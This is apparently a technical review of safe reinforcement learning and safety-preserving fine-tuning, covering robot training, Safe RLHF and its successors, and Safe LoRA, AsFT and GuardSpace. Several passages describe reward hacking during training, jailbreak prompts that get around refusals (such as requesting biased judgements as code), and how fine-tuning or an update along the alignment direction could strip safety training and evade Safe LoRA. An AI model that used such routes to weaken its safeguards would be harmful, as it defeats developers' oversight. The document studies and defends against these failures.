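*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a way to avoid collisions during training by letting the policy explore in a *world model* instead of on a real arm. The world model is a network that predicts the video that would follow from a given series of movements. One classifier scores the predicted frames for progress on the task, and a second network estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the next eight control steps. These networks still had to learn from collisions. For each of four groups of tasks, they were trained on 1,500 simulated runs, half of which included a collision.

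The policy update samples 16 trajectories from the same starting point. It rescales each trajectory's reward and cost by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then combines them as reward − η · cost, where η is the Lagrange multiplier. Because of the rescaling, η is no longer a fixed penalty per unit of predicted cost. In a group of two trajectories, for example, predicted costs of 0.01 and 0.02 become −1 and 1, and so do predicted costs of 0.1 and 0.8.

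The budget is also harder to interpret than a collision rate. A trajectory's cost is the average of its 16 highest predicted contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. The selected policy scored 0.101, but *SafeDojo* cautions that this doesn't show that the deployed robot meets the original constraint. An inspector couldn't compare 0.2 with accident records, which removes one of the main arguments for having a budget.

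The multiplier η also had little time to adapt, so it behaved much like the hand-tuned penalty weight it was supposed to replace. Training lasted between 20 and 100 updates, and with the chosen step size η can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so getting from 0.6 to 0.2 takes at least 40 updates. In a test on one task, starting η at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 led to safe success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%, respectively.

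The main test used SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm must complete tabletop tasks without touching an obstacle. All the methods started from the same OpenVLA-OFT model, which had already learned to imitate collision-free demonstrations. The last column averages the collision-free rates that the paper reports for 16 tasks. These rates include both failed and successful attempts at the tasks.

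| Method | Task success | Success without collision | Episodes without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 61.4% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |
| AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |

Constrained training made collisions less frequent, but more than a quarter of episodes still included one after training. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA in safe success came mostly from completing more tasks, since the two were almost equal in avoiding collisions. With obstacles in positions that hadn't occurred in training, the two had nearly the same rate of safe success (49.6% and 49.5%), and SafeVLA avoided collisions slightly more often (75.9% of episodes against 73.8%). AEGIS avoided collisions most often but completed the fewest tasks, and a robot that fails to reach the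 bowl has fewer chances to hit anything.

The gap in task completion was larger on physical robot arms. SafeDojo completed the task in 38 of 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the obstacle. SafeVLA completed it in 20 of 50, 18 of them without contact. These figures are rough because each task had only ten trials, but nearly all the difference is again in how often the robots finished the task.

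#### Paying for safety only near danger

A Lagrangian method includes the cost term in every update, even for states where the robot has nothing nearby to hit. Tayal and Nambi argue that this makes policies needlessly cautious. Their method, ShieldVLA, trains a separate network, the *safety critic*, to estimate the lowest safety margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Margins are positive in safe states and negative in violations. If the margins along a path are 2, 1, −0.5 and 3, a budget on cumulative cost might allow the one small violation, but under ShieldVLA's measure the path is unsafe because its lowest margin is negative.

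The policy update then raises only reward in states where the critic's estimate of the safety margin is above a small threshold, and only the estimated margin in other states. The method still has an adaptive multiplier tied to a cost budget, but it affects only the updates in unsafe states. The margins come from a vision-language model that rates camera frames for things such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

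In the results below, the first number is the share of 200 episodes in which the robot reached its goal without any violation. The second is the average cost per episode.

| Task | Unconstrained | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple simulated car | 8%, 45.7 | 22%, 2.66 | 32%, 1.30 |
| Indoor navigation (TurtleBot) | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 |
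| Safety-CHORES fetching | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.50 |
| Reaching past an obstacle (Franka arm) | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi report an average reduction in cost of 57% relative to SafeVLA, but the five reductions in their table average 47%, and comparing the summed costs gives 55%. The average gain in success they report, 13 percentage points, matches the table. ShieldVLA didn't have the lowest cost on Safety-CHORES navigation. A baseline built on control barrier functions, a technique for keeping a system inside a safe region, had a cost of 1.22 there but succeeded in only 24% of episodes.

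An experiment on the TurtleBot task helps explain where the improvement comes from. Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but used its estimate as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty instead of a switch. This version had a cost of 7.80 and a success rate of 33%, compared with 14.6 and 34% for SafeVLA and 6.90 and 54% for the full method. Most of the reduction in cost therefore came with the new critic and its supervision, while the whole gain in success came from the switch. This fits the argument that a penalty applied everywhere makes a policy overly conservative, though the evidence is from a single task.

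Replacing the graded margins with a plain collision signal lowered the cost further on the TurtleBot and Franka tasks, to 2.80 and 1.20, but success dropped to 31% and 25%. A collision detector is the easiest cost function to write and audit, but it gives no warning before contact, so the critic must estimate what distance is safe and errs towards stopping. On fetching, success instead rose from 49% to 60%, and cost rose from 5.50 to 7.14.

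ShieldVLA needs violations to train, and it incurs them in simulation. One limitation Tayal and Nambi name is that the policy must explore enough near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which is hard to arrange when accidents are very rare. They didn't test the method on a physical robot. The trained policy runs without a filter, and its costs remain above zero on every task.

Changes in the surroundings can raise those costs further. When Tayal and Nambi recoloured the obstacles in the TurtleBot task, SafeVLA's average cost rose from 14.6 to 22.6 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 7.8. The multiplier is fixed once training ends, so it can't adjust to such a change. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose updating it while the system is in use, but this would help only if the policy had learned to act on the multiplier's current value and the robot could still measure its costs.

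## Learning the cost when nobody can write it down

A simulator can report when a robot arm touches an obstacle, but no sensor detects a harmful answer. "Never mix bleach with ammonia" is a safety warning, and dropping the first word makes it dangerous advice. A list of banned words can't separate the two, but people usually can. So designers collect human judgements of responses, train a network to predict them, and use its predictions as the cost.

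*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts such a learned cost into a constrained Markov decision process for language models. It starts from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a model trained on those comparisons supplies the reward. It then adds a budget, a Lagrange multiplier and a second model for the cost.

### Separate labels for help and harm

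In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose which of two responses is better overall. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan follows the request but a refusal is safer, so each annotator has to decide how to weigh compliance against safety.

Dai and colleagues had annotators check each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The annotators then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

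The separate questions made annotators more consistent. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgements, so the cost model learns from noisy labels.

### Giving the cost a zero point

The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number R. Its training uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard model of comparisons:

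P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher should win 95%. These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged. This doesn't matter for a reward, but a cost budget needs an absolute scale. A cost model trained only on comparisons can learn which of two responses is more harmful without learning whether either is harmful.

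Dai and colleagues trained such a model as a check. It predicted 69.5% of the comparisons correctly but only 55.4% of the safe-or-unsafe labels. Their actual cost model C therefore learns from both. For a pair in which y_w is the more harmful response and y_l the less harmful one, the loss is

−ln σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − ln σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − ln σ(s_l · C(y_l))

The first term fits the model to the comparison. In the other two, s is +1 if annotators labelled the response harmful and −1 if harmless. A harmful response adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, but 2.13 if its cost is −2. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. The first cost model built this way predicted 95.6% of the labels and 74.5% of the comparisons correctly.

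### The constraint and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for all possible responses, so they constrained the average instead:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] ≤ d

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. They set the budget d to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two.

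The policy update uses proximal policy optimisation to raise (reward − λ · cost)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight. At λ = 4, reward has a weight of 0.2 and cost 0.8. The division keeps a large multiplier from making the updates too large. The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (Ĵ − d)

where Ĵ is a moving average of recent costs. Because the rule changes the logarithm, λ always stays positive. With the third round's settings, λ starts at 1 and α is 0.04. If the average cost is 2 and the budget −3, the excess is 5 and λ rises to e^0.2, or about 1.22.

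Training also includes a KL penalty against a reference model, but the safety doesn't come from that model. The first round's reference model was Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, which gave harmful responses to more than half of the evaluation prompts. Each later round used the model from the previous round as its reference.

### Three rounds of training

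In each round, Dai and colleagues collected responses from the current model, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set. When one such prompt asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined to answer but then described several possible weapons.

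Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, and 2.45% of those from Beaver-v3, the third-round model. Human judges also compared the models head to head. Beaver-v3's Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

To test the adaptive multiplier, the researchers also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

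The low rate of harm also depended on people choosing when to stop training. Long training against the same reward and cost models led to reward hacking, so the researchers used a small human evaluation to help pick a version from before this happened, both for their own method and for those they compared it with. The test prompts covered the same 14 categories of harm as the labels, and some came from the same attacks that had supplied training prompts, so the 2.45% rate was measured on familiar kinds of harm.

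### Nine safe answers and one harmful one

The learned costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so a budget of zero no longer rules out all harm. Nine responses at a cost of −1 and one at +8 have an average cost of −0.1, which is within the budget. The stricter budget of −3 excludes that set but allows nine responses at −5 and one at +8, which average −3.7.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(C) is the estimated probability that a response is harmful, so a very negative cost means only that harm is very unlikely. It doesn't represent a benefit that could make up for harm elsewhere. A cost of −5 means a probability of about 0.7%, and −10 about 0.005%. The difference hardly matters to a user, but moving one refusal from −5 to −10 offsets five points of cost from a harmful answer to somebody else.

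In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation". They took a model whose average cost was within the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint didn't make the model safer because it already met the constraint.

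Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). The average of the ten costs in the first example is then 0.8 instead of −0.1, and the average can reach zero only if no response has a positive cost.

This change has a mathematical price. No policy can bring the average of max(C, 0) below zero, so Slater's condition fails and the usual theory of Lagrange multipliers doesn't apply. Peng and colleagues use a penalty that never falls:

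λ ← min(λ + α · average of max(C, 0), λ_max)

Each policy update then raises only the reward for safe responses, and (reward − λ · cost)/(1 + λ) for harmful ones. ShieldVLA, the robot-training method, similarly applies its safety term only in states near danger.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains a model directly on safety comparisons and helpfulness comparisons, one after the other.

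| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Cost of 0 or less | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction training only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
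| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca shows compensation. Its average cost was −12.50, far below either budget Dai and colleagues used, yet more than 9% of its responses had a positive cost. RePO reduced that share to about 4%. It also slightly raised the average reward for both starting models, while Safe RLHF lowered it.

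RePO was trained with the same cost model that produced these percentages, which favours RePO. GPT-4 independently rated RePO safest too, but it judged 28% of the responses from RePO's version of Alpaca unsafe. Most of GPT-4's test prompts came from other datasets, so the results don't show how much of the gap between the cost model's 96% and GPT-4's 72% comes from harder prompts and how much from errors in the cost model. RePO still depends on the same labels as Safe RLHF, and it can't penalise a harmful response that the cost model scores below zero.

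### Absolute labels and a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the cost model in Safe RLHF is unreliable because it reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response recommends calling a locksmith. The cost model rated this response unsafe.

They attribute the problem to the comparisons, because the loss pushes the cost of one response above the cost of the other even when both are safe. In their example, a very safe response has a cost of −0.9, and annotators consistently rank another safe response as slightly more harmful. With five responses, there are ten comparisons but only five labels. They calculate that the comparisons then outweigh the labels and raise the slightly worse response's cost to about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero.

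However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so the labels don't lose weight as the number of comparisons grows. With that weighting, the best cost for the slightly worse response is −0.45, however many comparisons there are. The example therefore doesn't show a flaw in the published loss, although a trained cost model may still misjudge particular responses.

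Pandit and colleagues' cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 prompt–response pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. It outputs a cost between 0 and 1. Annotators had to label a response unsafe if it contained anything that could help a malicious user, whatever the user's intention. The classifier started from Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained for safety, so even this explicit cost depends partly on a pre-aligned model.

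The policy's training then maximises

J_r(π) − λ · max(J_c(π) − d, 0)

with a fixed λ. The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about this objective. If the largest possible reward is R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the budget by at most ε. For a maximum reward of 10 and an excess of 0.1, λ would have to be 100. The proof treats rewards as non-negative, and if they could range from −10 to 10, the same argument would require 200. In practice Pandit and colleagues chose λ by experiment. At λ = 30, every response they tested counted as safe, but many became much less helpful.

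The theorem doesn't solve the problem of averaging. RePO rectifies the cost of each response, whereas this objective rectifies only the average, and Pandit and colleagues say that it enforces safety in expectation. Nine responses with a cost of 0.1 and one with a cost of 0.95 would average 0.185. But because these costs can't be negative, a tight budget still limits harm. If the average is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of responses can have a cost of 0.5 or higher.

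Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They rated the new model more harmless on 677 and Safe RLHF more harmless on 455, with 40 ties. They rated the new model more helpful on 602 and Safe RLHF more helpful on 503, with 67 ties. The difference was much larger on 120 unseen *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around safety training. The new model gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, the new cost model scored those responses, and it had also guided the new policy's training. Pandit and colleagues haven't yet tested the new classifier and the fixed penalty separately, so it isn't clear which produced the improvement.

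Their evidence against the old cost model also conflicts with RePO's. They report that the model accepted only 94 of 1,000 responses (9.4%) from the Safe RLHF policy, while Peng and colleagues found that it accepted about 91% of the responses in their test. The prompts were different, but the gap is large enough that the two groups may also have used different versions of the model or different thresholds.

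### A budget for each response

Safety can also be enforced during generation, without changing the model's weights. Pandit and colleagues tested a simple version that generates ten responses and chooses the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any cost above the budget. It applies the penalty to each response separately, so one response can't compensate for another. More than 90% of the chosen responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. The method only works if at least one of the ten candidates is safe.

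Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, check the cost before the response is finished. Their method, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining budget z to the state:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ, starting from z₀ = d

Here cₜ is the cost of the token at step t, and dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later costs. With γ = 1 and a budget of 10, costs of 4, 0 and 7 leave budgets of 6, 6 and −1. Once z is zero or below, the response receives a prohibitive penalty, however helpful it is. Costs must never be negative, because otherwise a harmless closing paragraph could restore the budget that a harmful one had used.

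InferenceGuard generates several continuations, a few tokens at a time, and keeps the best ones. It judges unfinished responses with a small network that predicts whether they will finish within budget and how well they will do the task. A continuation gets the penalty if its predicted chance of staying within budget is 50% or lower. If no candidate is safe, InferenceGuard samples again and excludes the tokens that failed attempts used at the same positions.

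The title refers to a theorem that the best policy for the penalised problem stays within budget *almost surely*, meaning with probability one. This limits every response that has any chance of occurring, but it holds only under certain conditions:

- Some policy must be able to stay within the budget with probability one. If none can, every policy has an infinite expected penalty and the theorem says nothing.
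- The policy in use must be the best one for the penalised problem. A search through a limited number of continuations, guided by a trained network, may not find it.
- The cost function has to be given, and the theorem covers only the harm that it measures.

In the experiments, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses and 100% of Beaver-v3's within a cost budget of 10. The roughly 9% of Alpaca-7B's responses that exceeded the budget show the difference between the theorem's ideal policy and the practical search. Beaver-v3 had already been through three rounds of Safe RLHF. The costs came from Dai and colleagues' cost model, so these figures don't measure how often people would judge the responses harmful. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

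### Inferring a limit from behaviour

Robots can also have constraints that are hard to write down. Passengers in a self-driving car may find some manoeuvres uncomfortable or frightening even when nothing touches the car. An algorithm can learn such a constraint from demonstrations. If an expert driver regularly takes a longer route than the reward would favour, it can infer that something about the shorter route is forbidden. This approach, *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, replaces the written cost with recordings of experts, but the designer must know what reward the experts were pursuing. If they also cared about something the reward omits, such as the scenery, the algorithm may wrongly infer a safety rule from that preference.

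*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) learns the cost from comparisons instead of expert demonstrations, which are expensive to collect. Annotators say which of two runs is safer and whether each run is acceptable. Because the budget is also unknown, the method sets the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable runs at a learned cost of zero, as in Safe RLHF.

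They point out that an average can also mislead when a few runs cost far more than the rest, which happens because a robot that hits one obstacle often gets into further trouble. Comparisons show which runs cost more, but not how much more. Suppose nine runs cost 5 each and one costs 300, with a true budget of 25. The average is 34.5, well over budget. A learned cost model could give the nine acceptable runs −2 each and the bad one +3. It would get every comparison and label right, but its average would be −1.5, so training would treat the policy as safe.

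Li and colleagues' remedy is a *dead zone* of width δ above zero. For an unacceptable run, they change the loss from −ln σ(C) to −ln σ(C − δ), so that training keeps raising the run's learned cost C well past zero. At a cost of 3, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to C is 0.05 without a dead zone and almost 1 with δ = 10. They prove that this change gives more runs a high learned cost than the original loss does, and they report better safety and reward than earlier methods.

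The proof doesn't show that the learned costs match the true ones. In the example, the bad run would need a learned cost above 18 for the average to exceed zero. That number isn't in the comparisons or the labels, so the designer has to choose δ without knowing how severe the worst runs are. The policy will remain unsafe if δ is too small and become overcautious if it is too large.

Even these methods need annotators to judge safety separately. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers the harder case of ordinary preferences from many people, which mix several unknown objectives. This is closer to the feedback that most systems receive. Dai and colleagues found that annotators had trouble separating helpfulness from harmlessness, a distinction that is artificial, and wrote two guides to explain it. But mixed preferences contain less information about safety. If people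 prefer a short refusal to a long harmful answer, they may be rejecting the harm or the length. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on single overall preferences, its helpfulness improved clearly, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

### Prompts unlike the training data

A learned cost is useful only if the patterns in its training data also hold for new prompts and responses. Attacks on the Safe RLHF models show how this can fail. A direct request for a racist judgement didn't produce one, but the first-round model complied when asked for a Python program that used race to decide whether somebody was a good government official. A cost model whose harmful training examples are mostly ordinary prose may not detect harm in code.

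Dai and colleagues retrained their cost model in every round, but its accuracy at predicting safety labels still dropped, from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second. It was 85.9% in the third. The task seems to have become harder. The test data was collected in the same way as the training data, so accuracy could be even lower on a new kind of attack.

Training the policy makes the problem worse because it favours responses that the cost model wrongly accepts. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to answer a harmful request and the cost model wrongly scores ten of them below zero. An untrained policy would rarely choose one of the ten. But if they are also helpful, they get a high reward and a low cost, so training makes them more likely. The measured cost can then fall while actual harm rises. The KL penalty slows this drift, but it doesn't correct the cost model.

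A cost model can give a score of −5 to a prompt that resembles thousands of labelled examples or to one that resembles none, and the score doesn't show which. Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges, so its cost model has no examples of harm that builds up over a conversation. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their 2,500 examples can't cover the full range of unsafe prompts and that new jailbreaks may defeat their model. Covering new cases requires new labels, and each round of labelling for Safe RLHF took about two weeks of annotation and another week of quality checks.

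## Taking a safety subspace from an aligned model

Collecting human judgements for a learned cost takes weeks, and companies such as Meta have already done comparable work on language models that anyone can download. These models already refuse most harmful requests, so people who want one to summarise conversations or solve maths problems have little reason to define harm again. Further training only has to preserve those refusals, which doesn't require anyone to write a cost function or choose a budget.

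Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, write this aim as a constrained problem:

minimise the task loss of W + Δ

subject to ‖f_{W+Δ}(x) − f_W(x)‖ ≤ ε for every harmful prompt x

Here W is the aligned model's weights, Δ is the change that training makes to them, and f_W(x) is the aligned model's response to the prompt x. The constraint serves as a cost budget, but it limits departures from the aligned model instead of harm, so a better refusal would also count as a departure.

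Researchers built most of these methods for supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. It receives no reward and doesn't explore, so the concern is how it behaves after training. Reinforcement learning also changes weights and could use the same projections, but the evidence below comes from supervised fine-tuning.

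An aligned model can easily lose its safe behaviour when it is fine-tuned. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, which raised the attack success rate on a separate set of harmful requests from 3% to 96%. Fine-tuning on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples added, raised it to 87%. These rates count every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so they overstate the danger in the second case. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated the answers 4.66 on average after the harmful training and 2.25 after the ordinary training.

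### Safe LoRA: keeping what resembles alignment

Safe LoRA needs no data, only two sets of weights. For each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's:

V = W_aligned − W_base

Hsu and colleagues call V the *alignment matrix*, and they assume that its columns span the changes that made the model safe. The user first fine-tunes the aligned model with LoRA in the ordinary way, which gives an update ΔW for each layer. A projector then finds the part of the update that lies in the span of V:

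Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Safe LoRA computes the *cosine similarity* between ΔW and ĈΔW, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, the method replaces ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise it keeps the layer's ΔW unchanged, because the update also contains the new skill.

This formula doesn't give a useful projection when V is square. If V is invertible, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing and every similarity is 1. If V isn't invertible, (VᵀV)⁻¹ doesn't exist. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact projector cut the harmfulness score after harmful fine-tuning to 1.18. A numerical cut-off or rounding error in the inverse could explain why the projection had an effect.

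The main results use a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. C takes about 9 milliseconds to compute instead of 2.2 seconds, but it isn't a projection, which would multiply each direction by 1 or 0. If V scales a direction by σ, C multiplies it by σ²/‖V‖_F. For example, if V scales two directions by 0.03 and 0.04, ‖V‖_F is 0.05 and C's factors are 0.018 and 0.032. C's factors can't exceed V's largest, so if the base and aligned weights are close, C shrinks the whole update. Applying C to a layer may then have much the same effect as deleting that layer's update.

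The test on purely harmful data fits this reading. After Hsu and colleagues applied C to every adapted layer, the model performed almost the same as it had before fine-tuning. Its attack success rate was again 3.03%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, was 6.34, compared with 6.31 for the original. Since the training data contained nothing worth learning, the result can't show whether the method selectively removed the harmful effects of fine-tuning or removed nearly all its effects.

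Hsu and colleagues ran a better test on a mixed dataset of 1,000 dialogues with summaries and 100 harmful examples. On Llama-2, the method used a threshold of 0.35 and changed seven of the adapted matrices, about 11%. On Llama-3, it had to change about 35%. Both competing methods add training examples. SafeInstr adds safe answers to harmful requests, and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) adds refusals tied to a secret phrase, which the operator later inserts into users' prompts. The summary score in the table is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

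| Training | Llama-2 attack success | Llama-2 summary score | Llama-3 attack success | Llama-3 summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 34.0% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| LoRA | 45.5% | 50.7% | 20.6% | 49.4% |
| SafeInstr | 10.3% | 50.2% | 8.5% | 48.9% |
| BEA | 14.6% | 49.9% | 10.9% | 50.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 49.8% | 10.3% | 49.0% |

Here Safe LoRA preserved the new skill and removed most of the damage, though SafeInstr was safer on Llama-3. After training on 50,000 ordinary instructions, the attack success rate was 6.7% with Safe LoRA, 80% with SafeInstr and 83% with BEA. This comparison favors Safe LoRA, because SafeInstr and BEA each had only ten safety examples alongside the 50,000 instructions.

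### AsFT: penalising every other direction

Safe LoRA corrects each layer separately once training is over, although the layers learned to work together. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, suggest that these abrupt corrections harm performance. They build the restriction into training instead:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C_d)ΔW‖², where C_d = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

The *alignment direction* d is again the aligned weights minus the base weights. The penalty applies only to movement perpendicular to d, and λ sets its strength.

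Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move a model's weights before it became unsafe. They could move Llama-2's weights 13 times as far along d as in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and about 67 for Gemma-2. They call the safe region, which is long in one direction and thin in others, a "narrow safety basin".

They also found that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights almost exactly perpendicular to d, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.008 for random directions. Nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to d in a space with millions of dimensions, so this result is little evidence about harm. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues build on found that a model stays safe under moderate weight changes in random directions. Those directions are also almost perpendicular to d, so being perpendicular to d can't be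 what makes an update dangerous.

If d is one long vector, more than 99.9999% of a harmful update's squared length lies outside it, so AsFT penalises practically the whole update. An ordinary penalty on the size of the update, λ‖ΔW‖², would be almost the same and would need no base model. (If d is instead a square, invertible weight matrix, the formula gives the identity matrix again and there is nothing to penalise.) Yang and colleagues also tried restricting movement along d instead, which didn't reduce harm, as one would expect if updates barely move along d anyway. Comparing AsFT with the ordinary penalty would show whether d contributes anything.

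Whatever the reason, the penalty works well in their tests. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort news articles by topic, using 1,000 examples of which up to 20% were harmful. The *harmful score* is the share of responses to unseen malicious prompts that a moderation model judges unsafe. With 20% harmful data, the score was 46.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, 20.0% for Safe LoRA and 6.0% for AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was 83.8%, 80.0% and 82.8%, in the same order. Results were similar for any λ between 0.1 and 10, so λ doesn't need careful tuning.

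Some developers publish only the aligned weights. For those models, Yang and colleagues tested a variant of their method that fine-tunes on harmful data to find harmful directions, then steers training away from them. Across five dataset sizes, the variant's harmful score averaged 9.0%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2% for the standard version of the method.

### Projecting onto a subspace or out of it

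Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies inside its subspace, while SaLoRA, GuardSpace and safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) remove the part inside theirs.

The methods constrain updates differently because their subspaces describe different things. Safe LoRA's subspace comes from an earlier change to the weights. If that change made the model safe, similar changes ought to be safe too, so an update may move within the subspace. The other three methods use the model's activations or gradients on harmful prompts to find what its refusals currently depend on. Any movement within those subspaces could alter a refusal, so an update has to stay out of them. AsFT is like Safe LoRA, except that it discourages movement outside the subspace instead of removing it.

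An update can stay within the span of V and still undo the safety training. Subtracting V from the aligned weights would restore the base model and remove all of its safety training, yet −V lies entirely inside that span. Its similarity to its own projection is 1, so Safe LoRA with the exact projector would leave it unchanged, and AsFT's penalty on it would be zero. A low-rank adapter could reproduce only part of −V, and the harmful updates that Yang and colleagues measured hardly moved along d, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to undo safety training this way. An attacker might, and Hsu and colleagues warn that somebody who knows how Safe LoRA works may be able to get around it.

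### SaLoRA: protecting a layer's outputs

SaLoRA, a method from 2025, works on what an adapter adds to a layer's output. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe it, the method projects those additions into a subspace orthogonal to the model's original safety features. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the safety features, this amounts to using

W + (I − UUᵀ)BA

where BA is the LoRA update. A harmful prompt can still change the layer's output, but only in directions that the safety features don't use. In a layer with two outputs, where refusals depend only on the first, the adapter could change the second as much as it liked.

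Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA for their comparison but left it out because it did worse than all the other methods in their setup. One failed reproduction by the developers of a competing method is weak evidence against SaLoRA, since small differences in setup can have large effects.

### GuardSpace: protecting what a layer does with harmful prompts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues' own method, GuardSpace, restricts the inputs to which an adapter can respond. It starts by running harmful prompts through the aligned model and recording the input to each layer. These activations form a matrix X with one row for each input dimension and one column for each token. From X the method computes

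C = XXᵀ

which summarises the directions that the activations occupy. GuardSpace uses this matrix in two ways.

The first use is to choose where the adapter starts. Multiplying the layer's weights W by C emphasises whatever W does to harmful prompts, and a singular value decomposition then ranks the parts of W by that measure:

WC = UΣVᵀ, so W = UΣVᵀC⁻¹

GuardSpace freezes the parts with large singular values, which are supposed to produce refusals. It uses the parts with the 128 smallest singular values to initialize the adapter matrices B and A. Their product therefore starts as an existing part of the model that matters little for harmful prompts, rather than as zero, as in ordinary LoRA.

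The second use is to limit what the adapter can do later. The *null space* of C contains the directions that none of the recorded activations use. If the columns of Q̂ are the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero, they span the null space, and

P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ

projects onto it. GuardSpace replaces the frozen weights with W′ = W − BAP, so that the model is unchanged at the start, and it passes every input through P before the adapter sees it. Since PX = 0, the trained adapter B\*A\* has no effect on the recorded activations:

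(W′ + B\*A\*P)X = W′X = WX

For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and the harmful prompts produce the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The null space is then the third axis. The adapter can change how the layer responds to the third input, but it can't change the layer's output for either activation.

#### When tokens outnumber dimensions

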